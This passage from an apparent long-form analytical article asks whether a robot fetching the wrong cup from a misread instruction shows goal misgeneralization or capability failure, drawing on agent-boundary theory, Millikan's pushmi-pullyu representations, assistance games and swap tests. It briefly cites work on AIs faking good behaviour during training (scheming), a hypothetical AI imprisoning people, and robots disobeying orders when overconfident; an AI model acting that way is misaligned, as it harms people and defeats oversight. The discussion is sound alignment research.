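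Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it around the obstacles, even though it received its past rewards as an input, and did far worse than a player moving at random. Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen a similar failure. When a partner demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, their agent kept repeating the route alone. They call this objective misgeneralization and consider it unsurprising, because the agent's training partners had all been near-perfect.

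This is arguably a misreading. The partner's route serves as an instruction, because the agent uses it to find out what to do on a particular occasion. After watching the anti-expert, the agent navigates skilfully, but according to a wrong belief about the order. It may also have failed to register the penalties properly. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron in the agent's belief state that fired whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether the visit had gained or lost a point. But this is weak evidence, because other neurons could easily have encoded the reward.

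The case for goal misgeneralization seems stronger. As far as anyone can tell, the agent registered the partner's route accurately, but the route was wrong. The equivalent for the cup robot would be a user who wants the red cup but says "blue", and an encoder that correctly encodes "blue". Shah and colleagues point out that the agent could in principle have noticed from the rewards that it was visiting the wrong places. The cup robot's policy gets no such evidence.

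The agent that followed the anti-expert may not meet the capability condition in Shah and colleagues' definition. They intended the agent to notice the penalties, abandon its partner and find the order by exploring. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that their agent could not solve the task without a partner. Another agent eventually learned to find the order by trial and error, but in an easier version with four spheres on a small, flat field. This shows that the design allows such a skill, but not that a little tuning would bring it out in the agent that followed the anti-expert. If it wouldn't, that agent's failure would count as a capability failure under the definition it was meant to illustrate.

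It is also unclear whether the belief contains an order of spheres or just a path through the landscape, as Bhoopchand and colleagues note. They suggest moving the spheres when the partner leaves, while keeping their order the same. If the agent visited the new positions in the old order, it would have stored something much like a goal. If it retraced the old path, it would have stored a route, and the comparison with a goal encoding would be weaker.

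### Corrupted input, coherent behaviour

Both research groups also give examples of capability failure in which the input is plainly the cause. Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the images that the CoinRun agent received. Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map without doing anything coherent.

A misread instruction falls between these examples and the usual picture of goal misgeneralization. Like the altered images, it gives the policy bad input, but the robot still behaves coherently, as the CoinRun agent does when it runs past the coin. Whether the blue cups belong with the upside-down view or with CoinRun therefore depends on whether we classify failures by input or by behaviour. Both groups of researchers define the terms by behaviour, which favours calling the blue cups goal misgeneralization.

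The behaviour differs because the two kinds of corruption affect different inputs. A policy needs to see the scene at every step to steer, so an upside-down view ruins its movements. A misread instruction changes only the goal encoding, so the policy can still steer, at least when another goal's encoding is substituted for the correct one.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues produced something very like a substituted encoding by hand. They studied another of Langosco and colleagues' mice, which had always found cheese in the top right-hand region of its mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the top right-hand corner anyway. They found eleven channels in its network that tracked the position of the cheese. The network could therefore register cheese in new places, which counts against a simple perception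 failure. Perception still played some part, because the distance to the cheese helped predict whether the mouse would go to it.

They then changed a single number in one of those channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The mouse often went to the place that number represented and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't work for every place, and it worked less well for those far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. But where it worked, the mouse navigated competently in response to a false internal signal. Mini and colleagues describe this as retargeting the policy, which suggests they gave the mouse a new goal, but one could equally say they made it see cheese where there was none.

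## Where does the agent end, and who decides?

When Mini and colleagues edited a channel, they may have given their mouse a new goal or made it see cheese where there was none. Which one they did depends partly on whether the channel is part of the agent or part of the input the agent acts on. The same question applies to the cup robot's goal encoder. Researchers have proposed several ways to draw the agent's boundary, and they differ on whether the encoder falls inside it.

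### What the agent can change at will

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything it interacts with. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, so the boundary usually falls inside the machine. A robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors count as environment, as do a person's muscles and sense organs. The reward calculation is also outside the agent, even if it happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the agent's task. Parts of the environment remain outside the agent even if it knows exactly how they work, because it may still be unable to change them at will.

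One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its control system has components for interpreting sensor readings, navigating and moving the arm, while the learning agent only decides whether to search, wait or recharge. The components that interpret the sensors are in the same machine but outside the agent. By analogy, the cup robot's encoder is also outside the agent, because the policy receives an encoding and cannot choose a different one. In many VLAs the encoding also depends on the camera images, so the policy can influence its next encoding by moving the arm, but it is far from being able to set the encoding arbitrarily.

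The rule is harder to apply to the policy itself. A finished policy can't change its own weights either, so the rule, read literally, would put most of the policy's network outside the agent. Sutton and Barto have in mind a learner, which does change its weights. But when Figure trained Helix, the learning process adjusted the encoder's weights along with the policy's. So the rule supports a policy-only boundary if we ask what the policy can alter during a run, but a wider one that includes the encoder if we ask what the learning process can alter.

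Sutton and Barto allow for more than one boundary. They write that a complicated robot may contain several agents, and that a high-level agent's decisions may form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. This describes Helix well, since its System 2 supplies a vector to System 1. They also set an exercise about where to draw the line around a driver, whose actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, forces where the tyres meet the road, or choices of destination. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether it is "a free choice".

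The mathematics does not determine where the agent ends in the exercise. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that turns a history of actions and observations into an action, and an environment as a rule that turns such a history into an observation. These definitions are symmetric, so either side can be labelled the agent. The cup robot's encoder could therefore be an agent whose actions are encodings and whose environment is the policy, the arm and the user.

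### One robot, two values

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change what a theory predicts about a system without changing the system. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) begins with programs that learn to play video games. These programs often shrink each screen image before processing it, much like the software that hid the line from the maze mouse. We can treat the shrinking as part of the game or part of the player. The two descriptions contain different situations, so the choice affects the value function, which gives the reward a system can expect from each situation.

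Jiang's smallest example is a contextual bandit, a task in which a system sees a context, acts once and receives a reward. It has two equally likely contexts, A and B, and only one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can represent only one estimate, 0.5 for both contexts.

If telling A from B is the agent's job, the true values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong in both contexts. But if the environment merges A and B before the agent receives anything, the same learner with the same data faces a single context that yields 1 half the time. That context's true value is 0.5, so the estimate is exactly right.

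The difference carries over into a standard kind of performance guarantee:

v ≥ v\* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v is the expected reward of the learned policy and v\* is the best achievable. C depends on how well the data cover the possible actions, and equals 1 in this example. The error from imperfect fitting, ε, is 0. The last term, ε_approx, is the average squared gap between the true values and the closest estimate the learner can represent.

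With two contexts, ε_approx = ½(1 − 0.5)² + ½(0 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. With one merged context, ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. The system has only one action, so it earns 0.5 on average in either case. The guarantee of −0.5 is true but useless, because no reward is below 0. To fix this, Jiang proposes an analysis that uses only averages over data the system would naturally generate, which gives 0.5 under both descriptions.

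The same treatment applies to the cup robot. In the earlier case, users also make 100 requests for the blue cup, so 40 of the 140 blue encodings are misreadings. The robot scores 1 each time it delivers the cup the user asked for.

| | Whole-system boundary | Policy-only boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the agent | The user's words | The blue encoding |
| Value of going for the blue cup | 0 if the user asked for red, 0.95 if blue | 0.68 |
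| Robot's average score over the 140 requests | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Best achievable average | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The robot gets the same score under both boundaries. But that score is 0.27 below the best achievable if the agent includes the encoder, and optimal if the agent is the policy alone. This matches Jiang's general result that the expected return of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, while the optimal policy and its value do.

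In the original example, the system succeeded in 57% of runs and the policy in 95%. Moving the agent's boundary cannot by itself raise the score from 57% to 95%, because the user's wishes still determine the reward. The policy scores 95% only when the engineer measures it against the encoding instead of those wishes. Anyone who uses that figure to excuse the policy therefore needs to justify that standard, for example by arguing that the policy's job in this design is to follow its encoding.

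### Would it adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for agents by experiment. Roughly, they count something as an agent if it would change how it chooses its actions when the effects of those actions changed. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

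A thermostat by itself fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone changed the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, whose weights no longer change.

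An engineer could try this on the cup robot by altering the policy so that the blue encoding sends the arm to the red cup. A frozen encoder would keep producing the same encodings, so users who asked for blue would get red. If the engineer resumed training only the encoder, it could learn to produce the blue encoding when users ask for red. Similarly, if the engineer reversed the arm's left and right commands, the policy would probably steer the wrong way until someone retrained it. By this test, the encoder and the policy are not agents, either separately or together, and the agent has to include the training process.

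That result is awkward for discussions of goal misgeneralization, because it also implies that the trained CoinRun network is not an agent. But a language model can adapt to a conversation without any change to its weights, as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper adopts a version of Kenton and colleagues' definition and treats agency as a matter of degree. If the cup robot's encoder is a language model that keeps the conversation in its input, a user could say "no, crimson means red", and the encoder might interpret the next request correctly. Because it can adapt in this way, such an encoder would have a better claim to agency than the policy that uses its output.

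Kenton and colleagues also have a procedure for grouping a system's decisions into agents by the objectives they respond to. Applied to a simple actor-critic system, it finds two agents, because the actor's objective is to follow the critic's advice and the critic's is to predict the reward. A coarser diagram of the same system has only one agent, and they consider that accurate too. By this reasoning, an encoder and policy trained on a single measure of error would probably count as one agent, while an encoder trained separately to match sentences with similar meanings might count as another.

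A shared objective is not reliable evidence of a single agent, though. When Kenton and colleagues model a robot that helps a human and shares the human's objective, their procedure merges the two into one agent. They think this is a mistake that happens because the example breaks one of the procedure's assumptions, and they hope to fix it.

### Agency relative to a frame

The results of this procedure also depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out a system's actual objective but includes a direct cause of it, the procedure labels the cause as the objective. For example, if an engineer models which cup arrives but not whether the user is satisfied, the procedure may label the arrival of a particular cup as the robot's goal.

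Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgment about agency depends on choices the observer makes. They start from a common view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Each condition requires the observer to make a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

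For the cup robot, the observer must choose whether the encoder is part of the agent, and whether the reach for the blue cup originates in the policy or in the encoding that triggered it. The observer must also choose whether the goal is "fetch the requested cup" or "fetch the encoded cup", and what counts as adapting. A policy that moves the arm differently when the cups move is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the observer sees it as one fixed rule that always gives the same response to the same input.

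Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". Agency could then not be an objective feature of anything. There is also a practical problem. If the robot's goal depends on where an observer draws the agent's boundary, a manufacturer could clear its product of pursuing a wrong goal by drawing that boundary narrowly enough.

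The best reply is that an answer can be relative to a choice and still be objective once the choice is stated. A train passenger can be at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both are matters of fact. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which also defines agents relative to choices such as what counts as outside and over what period, makes a similar point. It treats these choices as part of specifying the thing under study and compares systems only under matching choices. By that standard, a manufacturer that scores its own policy against the encoding could not claim to outperform a rival's robot scored against users' words.

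Kagan and colleagues' own proposal has the same problem. They distinguish systems that react without memory, systems that have memory but process information by fixed rules, and systems whose rules change as a result of their own activity. They argue that only the last kind can be agents. But someone still has to choose which system to examine. A frozen encoder and policy may process every request by fixed rules, but if the system also includes a training process that learns from failed deliveries, its rules change. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy when one information-processing system operates inside another.

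The reply is limited, however, because Abel and colleagues have not yet formally defined a frame. They also have no equations for moving between frames, whereas physicists can convert a speed measured from the train into one measured from the track. They leave open how to choose a frame, although they suggest that a good one might help predict or explain what a system does.

### Four boundaries around a blue cup

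There are other possible boundaries besides the policy-only and whole-system ones. Kenton and colleagues' test brings in the training process. One could also include the user, as Miehling and colleagues do in describing agentic systems where a human sets the task, clarifies it and approves some of the actions. Each boundary suggests a different account of the 38 blue cups.

| Inside the agent boundary | Description of the 38 blue cups |
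|---|---|
| Policy | Competent work on a wrong input from the environment |
| Encoder and policy | Goal misgeneralization, or a capability failure if the encoder could not easily have learned the new wording |
| Encoder, policy and training process | A gap in training, which covered only the canonical instructions |
| Encoder, policy, training process and user | A misunderstanding that the user can often correct by asking again |

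If the agent includes the training process, a wrong goal is harder to find. The training objective was low error on the canonical instructions, and training achieved it. If training continues after the robot goes into use, with failed deliveries as new data, the blue cups are ordinary mistakes made during learning. Designers who wanted a robot that obeys any wording could still object that the objective was narrower than that, but that is a flaw in how they specified the task.

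Adding the user changes the score as well as the description. In the original example, 43 of the 100 requests fail. If all 43 users repeat the request in the canonical wording, the robot should deliver the red cup to about 41 of them, for a total of 98. If they try another paraphrase instead, again with a 60% chance that the encoder reads it correctly, the total is about 82. Either way, most of the failures become delays, but only if the mistakes are reversible. Repeating the request doesn't help if the robot has already emptied a cup into the sink.

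### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary of dependable computing makes several of these descriptions compatible. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Each component is itself a system with its own boundary, so the same terms apply at every level.

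A blue cup could come about like this:

1. Training leaves the encoder with weights that give "crimson" the encoding for blue. This is a fault, and it stays dormant until somebody uses the word.
2. A user asks for "the crimson one". The fault becomes active and produces an error inside the encoder.
3. The encoder passes the blue encoding to the policy. At this point the encoder has failed.
4. The encoder's failure is an external fault for the policy, which receives the encoding, and an internal fault for the robot, which contains the encoder.
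5. The robot delivers the blue cup, so the robot has failed too. If the user is a waiter with an order to fill, the robot's failure is in turn an external fault for the waiter.

Module-level attribution describes the third step and system-level attribution describes the fifth, so both can be correct about the same blue cup. An engineer who says that the encoder failed has not shown that the robot worked properly, because on these definitions the encoder's failure is part of the explanation for the robot's failure.

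The policy delivered correct service if it was specified to fetch the encoded cup, but it also failed if it was specified to fetch the cup the user wants. Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. Here the vulnerability would be the policy's inability to check its encoding. They also measure one system's trust in another by how little it does to tolerate the other's failures, and they add that such trust may be "unthinking or unwilling". By that measure, the cup robot's policy trusts its encoder completely, since it does nothing to tolerate encoding failures.

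This vocabulary has no special term for a wrong goal. In its terms, a robot that drops the red cup and one that smoothly delivers the blue cup have both failed to provide correct service. So although we can use it to blame both the encoder and the robot without contradiction, we can't use it to decide whether the robot's failure is goal misgeneralization or a capability failure.

### What no redrawing changes

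Where the observer draws the agent's boundary doesn't change how the arm moves. 38 users still get a blue cup, and 57% of users still get what they asked for. The boundary also doesn't change the effect of swapping a part. When Yin and Zhang replaced the language module's output, success would have risen by just as much if they had called the module part of the environment.

Where we draw the agent's boundary affects the best achievable score, whether an input counts as new to the agent, which goal seems to explain the behaviour, and whether there is an agent at all. Two engineers could agree on every movement, delivery and swap and still disagree about whether the robot pursued the wrong goal. More tests would not settle that disagreement, because it is about the boundary or the standard of success. The engineers could still argue about which choice is better, using at least four kinds of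 reason.

### Reasons to prefer one boundary

While the robot is running, the policy has to act on whatever encoding it receives, so it seems unfair to hold the policy responsible for a misreading. This gives some support to treating the policy alone as the agent. But we can excuse the policy and still say that the robot as a whole pursued the wrong cup, because the robot as a whole received the user's actual words.

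Joint training is a better reason to include the encoder in the agent. When an encoder and a policy are trained together, a vector means "blue" largely because the policy fetches the blue cup in response to it. In principle, an engineer could swap the encoder's vectors for red and blue, adjust the policy to match, and the robot would behave exactly as before. Since the vectors get their meaning from how these two parts were trained together, it would be odd to draw the agent's boundary between them. The argument is weaker when the parts communicate in ordinary language, as in Gemini Robotics 1.5, because "pick up the blue cup" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the action model.

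Joint training does not guarantee a single goal, however. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned together and still ended up with different targets.

The best boundary for predicting behaviour depends on what the observer can see. An engineer who reads the encoding and predicts that the robot will deliver the cup it specifies will be right in 95 of the 100 runs. A user who hears only the request and predicts that the robot will deliver the red cup will be right in 57. The policy-only description is therefore very useful to the engineer but no use to the user, who never sees the encoding. It helps the engineer less when the encoding has drifted, since a drifted encoding doesn't correspond to any particular cup.

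When the question is how a robot behaves in use, the strongest consideration seems to be what people deploy. A household gets an encoder and a policy in one machine, and it can't send requests to the policy alone. The training process usually stays with the company, and a user may or may not be there to notice a mistake and ask again. This favours the whole-system boundary for the cup robot, but it could favour a narrower one for other products. If a company supplied only an action model and its customers attached their own orchestrators, the action model would be the deployed system, and a wrong sentence from an orchestrator would come from outside it. The boundary would still include an encoder as well as the policy, because the action model has to encode that sentence before it can act.

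## Does the encoding record what was said or what the agent wants?

Even if the goal encoder is part of the agent, its encoding could play either of two roles. It might work like a belief about what the user said, in which case the 38 blue cups come from a false belief, like that of the waiter who mishears "tea". Or it might be the robot's goal for that run, in which case a wrong encoding is a wrong goal. Philosophers have a standard test for telling beliefs from goals, but a goal encoding counts as both by that test.

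### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but they differ in what should happen when a list and the basket disagree. If both lists say butter and the basket contains margarine, the shopper has made a mistake and should change the basket, while the detective should change his list. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*). Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls the shopper's kind of list directive and the detective's kind descriptive. Desires are directive, and beliefs are descriptive.

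Suppose the encoding stands for blue. If the arm brings a red cup, the mistake is in the policy, so the encoding is directive. But if the user asked for red, the mistake is in the encoding, so it is descriptive. Whether we call the encoding directive or descriptive depends on whether we compare it with what the arm does or with what the user said.

A shopper who takes down a shopping list over the phone is in the same position. If his partner says "butter" and he writes "margarine", the list is a bad record of the call, but he still follows the list correctly when he buys margarine.

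### Describing and directing at once

Millikan argues that some representations both describe a fact and direct an action, and names them after the two-headed pushmi-pullyu in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, when a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call describes a fact, that there is food here now, and directs the chicks to come and eat. The chicks probably respond to the call directly, without forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat and working out what to do.

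The call's directive and descriptive contents both depend on what such calls have done in the past. Hens still make the call because it has brought chicks to food, and this function makes it directive. It is also descriptive, because it can bring chicks to food only if there is food where the hen calls. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a discussion of the wider theory, distinguishes the producer, which makes the sign, from the consumer, which acts on it.

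The goal encoder and the policy fit these roles well, with training in place of natural selection. Training favoured the blue encoding because it led the arm to the blue cup, which counted as a success only when the instruction asked for that cup. On Millikan's account, the encoding therefore directs the arm to fetch the blue cup and also describes the user as having asked for it. When the encoder misreads a request for the red cup as a request for the blue one, the policy can still carry out the directive part, but the descriptive part is false. This would explain why "wrong goal" and "mishearing" both seem to fit.

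The comparison is only an analogy, since Millikan was writing about animals and people. Some philosophers also object that her wider theory implies every representation is double in this way, so a double encoding would not be unusual.

A honeybee's dance directs other bees to nectar, but Millikan notes that a bee ignores a dance pointing to a place it knows to be a large body of water. A policy could perhaps similarly reject an encoding that stood for a cup that wasn't on the table. But when all four cups are in view, this check wouldn't catch a mistaken encoding for blue.

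### A literal robot and an assistant

The cup robot's policy acts on z without checking it, so whatever the encoder outputs is the goal for that run. We can call this the literal robot. Millikan finds something similar in strict orders, such as "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp", which are meant to give the hearer an intention directly, without the hearer making a decision first.

The alternative is an assistance game, in which the robot's goal is whatever the human wants, which it has to find out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this. The human and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both their actions, and the human's preferences θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it observes the human.

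The researchers add that the robot's objective should always be to serve the human, not simply to copy the human's desires. Someone's behaviour in the morning may show a desire for coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" What the robot learns about coffee should only help it serve that person. Likewise, an assistant that fetches the blue cup by mistake wants the user to have the right cup and falsely believes it is the blue one.

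The literal robot and the assistant could have the same structure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human and robot can play the game optimally even if the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its belief about θ. We can therefore write the assistant's policy as π(a | s, b), where b is the belief, just as we wrote the literal robot's as π(a | s, z). In both, one part processes language and passes a set of numbers to another part that moves the arm. But b can divide probability between the cups, such as 0.4 for red and 0.6 for blue, whereas z stands for one cup.

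One way to tell the robots apart is by what would change their behavior. The shopper who wrote "margarine" by mistake can say he bought it "because you asked for it". He loses that reason when his partner replies "I said butter", whereas a shopper who just wanted margarine would still want it.

The user's reaction is a better test than a new instruction, because a new instruction also gives the literal robot a new encoding, which may change its course. If the user frowns at the blue cup and reaches for the red one, the assistant can treat this as information about which cup the user wanted. The frown cannot change the literal robot's goal if only the instruction goes into its encoder.

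### Lava and unfamiliar words

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to objectives that people write down. In its example, an engineer builds a robot to cross grass and dirt. She trains a perception system to recognize the terrain and defines the reward in terms of its output. When the robot meets lava, the perception system produces a meaningless classification, so the reward becomes arbitrary and the robot may drive into the lava.

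This episode is a close precedent for a misread instruction, because a perception error in new conditions corrupts the objective. The paper classifies the episode as a misspecified reward. Alice specified the reward partly through the terrain predictors, so their errors make the reward wrong.

The proposed remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Let w̃ be the reward Alice wrote, w\* the one she had in mind, and M̃ the training environment:

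P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Alice is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she would like in the training environment. That environment contained no lava, so a reward that ignores lava and one that penalizes it produce the same behaviour there. The robot should therefore treat both as equally likely to be what she meant, and avoid the lava to be safe.

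The cup robot's training similarly left unclear whether the goal was to fetch the cup the user asked for or the cup the encoder's output specified. A robot that reasoned like this would treat both goals as possible when a user said "the crimson one".

But caution is harder with cups. The robot can drive around lava, but it can't compromise between a red cup and a blue one, so it has to ask, guess or do nothing. It also has to notice that the wording is new. In the paper's harder experiments, Alice had built no lava detector, and the robot avoided lava by reasoning from its raw observations. The cup robot's policy never receives the raw words, so this kind of caution would have to start in the encoder.

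### When is it worth asking?

Suppose an assistant hears "the crimson one, please" and considers only the red and blue cups. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Its encoder estimates that a user who wants the red cup would say these words with probability 0.2, and a user who wants the blue cup with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives:

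P(blue | words) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6

The misreading is in the 0.3, since people who want a blue cup almost never call it crimson. The method resembles pragmatics, where listeners interpret words by considering what else the speaker could have said. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of "some of the apples are red". Listeners infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

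Suppose the right cup is worth 1, the wrong cup is worth 0, and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1 for time and annoyance. Assume the robot never drops a cup and always understands the answer. Fetching the blue cup immediately has an expected value of 0.6. Asking guarantees the right cup, so it is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The robot therefore asks, the user says "red", and the misreading reduces the value by only 0.1. In general, the robot should ask whenever its probability for the most likely cup is below 1 minus the penalty for asking, which is 0.9 here.

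*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this calculation. It compares acting with asking under the agent's current belief, and chooses the best of several questions that a language model suggests. It also allows for the person correcting the agent after it acts, which can make acting first the better choice. If the cup user can exchange a wrong cup with a penalty of 0.2, acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than asking.

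The assumption that the robot understands the answer matters a lot, because the answer also goes through the encoder. Suppose the encoder reads the answer correctly only 60% of the time and otherwise mistakes it for the name of the other cup. If the answer seems to be "red", the two cups are equally likely, so the robot has no reason to switch from blue. Asking is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, less than guessing. The robot could probably avoid this by asking "red or blue?", which makes an answer in familiar words more likely.

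### Confidently wrong

Now suppose the encoder's estimates are worse, and the assistant is 99% sure that the user wants blue when the user wants red.

| Robot's probability for blue | Expected value of fetching blue | Expected value of asking | Robot's choice | Actual value if the user wanted red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Asks | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9 | Fetches blue | 0 |

The robot is right not to ask if such confident readings are wrong only 1 time in 100. But in the four-cup example, the encoder reads 40 of 100 requests for red as blue. An assistant that was 99% sure of every reading would never ask and would fetch 40 wrong cups, just like the literal robot. If it was 99% sure of the correct readings but only 60% sure of the wrong ones, it would ask 40 questions and score 60 + 40 × 0.9 = 96. The assistance game helps only if the robot has some doubt about its misreadings.

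In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) find a similar weakness in robots that treat orders as evidence of what a person wants. They prove that an ideal robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that follows every order literally, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. But the proof assumes the robot has an accurate model of the person. If the model leaves out things the person cares about, the robot can become overconfident and disobey too often, and may do worse than one that follows orders literally.

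"Should Robots Be Obedient?" recommends that imperfect robots err on the side of obedience. This is sensible when the robot knows what the order was, as it always does in the paper's model. It doesn't help with a misread instruction, because an obedient robot that takes "the crimson one" as an order for the blue cup will fetch the blue cup.

Better questions don't remove the difficulty either. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a robot that can identify which aspects of a task a person's teaching covered poorly, and uses this to choose the robot's questions. In simulation, the method beat a standard one by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. But the robot needs some indication of what it doesn't know, which a confident misreading doesn't provide.

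### Understanding a request and pursuing it

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (Soares, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that better language understanding is enough to fix a confident misreading. It describes two imaginary AIs that both seem to be trying to make people happy during training. One pursues a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones, and it eventually locks people in cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other has a mixture of goals other than happiness that happened to make people happy in training, and the balance between those goals shifts in new conditions.

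Soares worries that people lump these problems together and dismiss both by arguing that a smarter AI would know what we mean by "happiness". Soares agrees that it probably would, but says the hard part is getting the AI to pursue the concept it understands.

Robots already show a modest version of this gap. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, probes could recover the requested object from the networks even when the arms went to a different one. Similarly, a literal robot might contain a language model that could explain that crimson is a shade of red, yet still produce the goal encoding for blue if training had never connected that knowledge to the encoding. An assistant should benefit more from better understanding, because its actions depend on its belief about what the user wants. But this dependence is an assumption of the formal model, and engineers would still have to build it into a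 real network.

Soares also objects to the word "misgeneralization", because it suggests that the AI had the right concept and extended it badly. Primates who invent condoms aren't misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, since they never had that concept as a goal. In the comments, Steven Byrnes replied that "generalization" can neutrally describe how a system trained in some situations acts in others, and that "mis" expresses the programmer's view of the result. Another commenter, Joe, still thought the word implied a naturally correct way to generalize, and suggested "malgeneralization". Another argued that a "behavioral goal" is the thing that misgeneralizes, meaning a goal that an observer ascribes to a system to model its behaviour.

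If these defenders are right, the label doesn't depend on whether the encoding is a belief or a goal. The literal robot and the overconfident assistant both fetch 40 blue cups, and a programmer who wanted red ones could say that both misgeneralized. This fits the published definitions, which are also based on behaviour. However, the two robots would react differently if the user frowned, and the shared label doesn't capture that difference.

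One commenter, who had worked on Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, would not apply the term to the AI with the wrong concept of happiness. The commenter's reason is that if the AI still does well by its training objective, the fault lies in the objective. The cup robot was trained only on canonical instructions, so it is unclear whether its training objective covers "the crimson one" at all. The commenter concedes that it is "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the conditions of training.

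### Is there a slot for the goal?

Asking whether an error comes from a false belief or a wrong goal assumes that beliefs and goals are separate inside the system. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, doubts that neural networks always work this way. People discussing AI risk often picture a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", which contains the system's knowledge, reasoning and skills. In this picture, if training changes what is in the slot, the same engine pursues a different goal.

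Carlsmith calls goal-directedness clean when an agent's goals can be separated from its beliefs and capabilities. In the messy kind, behaviour comes from a tangle of impulses, desires and rules of thumb, and this separation is hard to make. Humans are probably somewhere in between. A bond trader, for example, may do very well by relying on instincts that would fail in another market, and it would be hard to say which of those instincts are beliefs about bonds and which are preferences.

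A goal-conditioned policy has a dedicated slot for the goal, z, but z may not contain the whole goal. The policies in *Encoded but Not in Control* mostly followed the scene instead of the instruction, which looks more like a learned tendency of the policy than a goal stored in z. Even when the cup robot works properly, z only identifies a cup. The policy's weights hold the tendency to fetch that cup, keep it upright and let go at the right moment.

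Carlsmith admits to being unclear about the distinction and is mainly concerned with systems much more capable than a robot that fetches cups. Still, if a network mixes goals and beliefs, there may be no definite answer to whether a misread instruction gave it a false belief or a wrong goal.

Millikan suggests that separate beliefs and desires evolved later than representations that both describe the world and direct action, because an animal can use separate beliefs and desires only if it can combine facts with aims. An assistance game separates beliefs from desires by design, but training a robot to turn sentences into movements doesn't require the robot to separate them.

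## Can an experiment locate the fault in the encoder or the policy?

Even if a network doesn't keep beliefs and goals separate, an engineer can change one part at a time and observe the effect. The most direct such experiment is a swap test, in which the engineer replaces one module's output with a correct one, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the failure goes away.

Swap tests are good at finding changes that would make a robot succeed, but much worse at showing which module was at fault, because changing either the encoder or the policy can often fix the failure.

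### How a swap test works

For the cup robot, the test takes three runs in the same scene:

1. The user gives the canonical instruction for the red cup, and the engineer records the encoding.
2. The user says "the crimson one, please", and the robot fetches the blue cup.
3. The user says "the crimson one, please" again, but the engineer overwrites the new encoding with the recorded one before it reaches the policy.

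In the third run, the robot should fetch the red cup. Over the 40 misread requests, the swap would raise the number of red cups fetched from 0 to about 38 instead of all 40, because the policy still fails 5% of the time.

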